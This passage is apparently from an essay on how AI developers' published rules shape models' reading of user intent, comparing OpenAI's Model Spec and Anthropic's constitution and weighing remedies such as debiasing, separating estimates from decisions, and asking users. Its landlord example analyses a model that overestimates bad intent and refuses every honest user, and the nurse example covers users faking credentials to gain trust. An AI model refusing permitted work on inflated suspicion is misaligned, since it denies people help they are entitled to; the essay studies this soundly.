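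The revision also limits what a model may do with its conclusions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about users who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help them reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. Under another rule, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation with nothing real at stake.

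Anthropic's constitution for Claude also mixes the two kinds of instruction. Anthropic asks Claude to treat users as relatively trusted adult members of the public when it has no other information, and counts assuming bad intent on thin evidence as excessive caution. Other instructions concern only what Claude does.

| Instruction | Company | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume that users have ordinary, reasonable goals | OpenAI | Belief |
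| Use conversations and memories to understand people's intentions | OpenAI | Belief |
| Don't assume bad intent on thin evidence | Anthropic | Belief |
| Assume best intentions when only some readings are acceptable | OpenAI | Worded as belief, but works better as action |
| Treat users as relatively trusted adults | Anthropic | Both |
| When intent is unclear, give an answer that suits several readings or make a safe guess | OpenAI | Action |
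| Don't treat a predicted decision as a decision | OpenAI | Action |
| Refuse very dangerous tasks even if almost every user is harmless | Anthropic | Action |

A rule about how a model should act can still require it to interpret what a user means. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now lets users explicitly override the principle that a model should control its side effects. When the manager who wants the cheapest carrier says that "nothing else matters", the agent can't apply the principle until it decides whether the manager has explicitly accepted more pollution.

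OpenAI doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", as it wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Yet the same explanation tells models to consult the Model Spec's preamble, which includes broad goals such as benefiting people, when it is unclear how the rules apply. OpenAI therefore lets values guide how models interpret its rules, but not whom they obey.

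These documents describe what the companies want and aren't evidence of how the models interpret people. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the new version of the Model Spec.

Publishing a charitable assumption can also make it less accurate. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* illustrates this with a user who claims to be a nurse. Suppose 95 out of 100 people who make this claim are nurses. Once people learn that the claim works, the number of impostors rises from 5 to 45, and only 95 out of 140, or 68%, are telling the truth. A model that still assumes 95% is too trusting. The proposed solution is a policy that still works when users know about it, perhaps by trusting only signals that are hard to fake, such as a long history of conversations about nursing. A model that updates its beliefs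 honestly will also become more suspicious of real nurses, through no fault of theirs.

### Comparing the remedies

If a model treats immoral readings of a request differently from equally well-supported innocent ones, its developer could remove the difference, keep it, separate how the model interprets the request from how it decides to respond, or have the model ask the user what they meant.

The obvious remedy for a distortion is to remove it. Consider 100 landlords, 5% of whom are harassers, where refusing an honest landlord causes a loss of 1 and helping a harasser causes a loss of 10. A model that helps them all causes a loss of 50. A model that overestimates harassment at 12% will refuse them all, for a loss of 95. Too much trust also increases the loss. If the true rate is 12% and the model estimates 5%, it will help everyone, for a loss of 120, when refusing everyone would have led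 to a loss of 88.

Developers might overcorrect. Harassers may be more likely than other people to write "nothing in writing", and a model trained to give harmful and harmless readings the same probability would have to ignore that. Developers should therefore correct the model only on requests where the evidence is known to support both readings equally. They also shouldn't assume that changing how a model judges side effects solves the problem, since that is a different task.

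Keeping the asymmetry is reasonable for questions about the word "intentionally" itself. If a user asks whether a company polluted a river intentionally, the model should probably use the word as other English speakers do. When the model interprets requests, however, a bias built into its estimate of intent is hard to adjust, even if someone could defend suspicion as a safety margin or trust as good manners. A housing charity and a debt collector might want different levels of caution from the same model, but both would have to start from the same biased estimate.

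Interpreting a request separately from deciding how to respond moves any margin of caution into the rule for weighing the consequences of mistakes, where people can see it. Developers can check the estimates of intent against what senders really wanted, and debate the rule without changing those estimates. This is close to Jeffrey's division of labour between assigning probabilities and deciding how to act.

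Estimating and deciding may be hard to separate in practice. In the orchard experiments, people's estimates rose once a decision depended on them, and a model could do the same even if instructed to estimate first and decide later. Having one model estimate and another decide would help, provided the first doesn't know what the second will do with the estimate. Douglas's objection would remain, because people would still have labelled the borderline cases in the training data.

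Asking works best with users like the manager, who can answer in a few seconds and lose nothing by being honest. But constant questions are a burden, and OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. The decision to ask also depends on the stakes, so asking doesn't eliminate value judgments.

The wording of the question matters too. Asking "Do you want to harass your tenant?" insults an honest landlord, and a dishonest one will just say no. A helpful assistant might instead ask any landlord, "Has the tenant agreed to leave, or should I draft an offer?" This accuses nobody, and an honest landlord's answer gives the assistant what it needs to write the letter. A harasser can still lie, but he will get only a draft offer.
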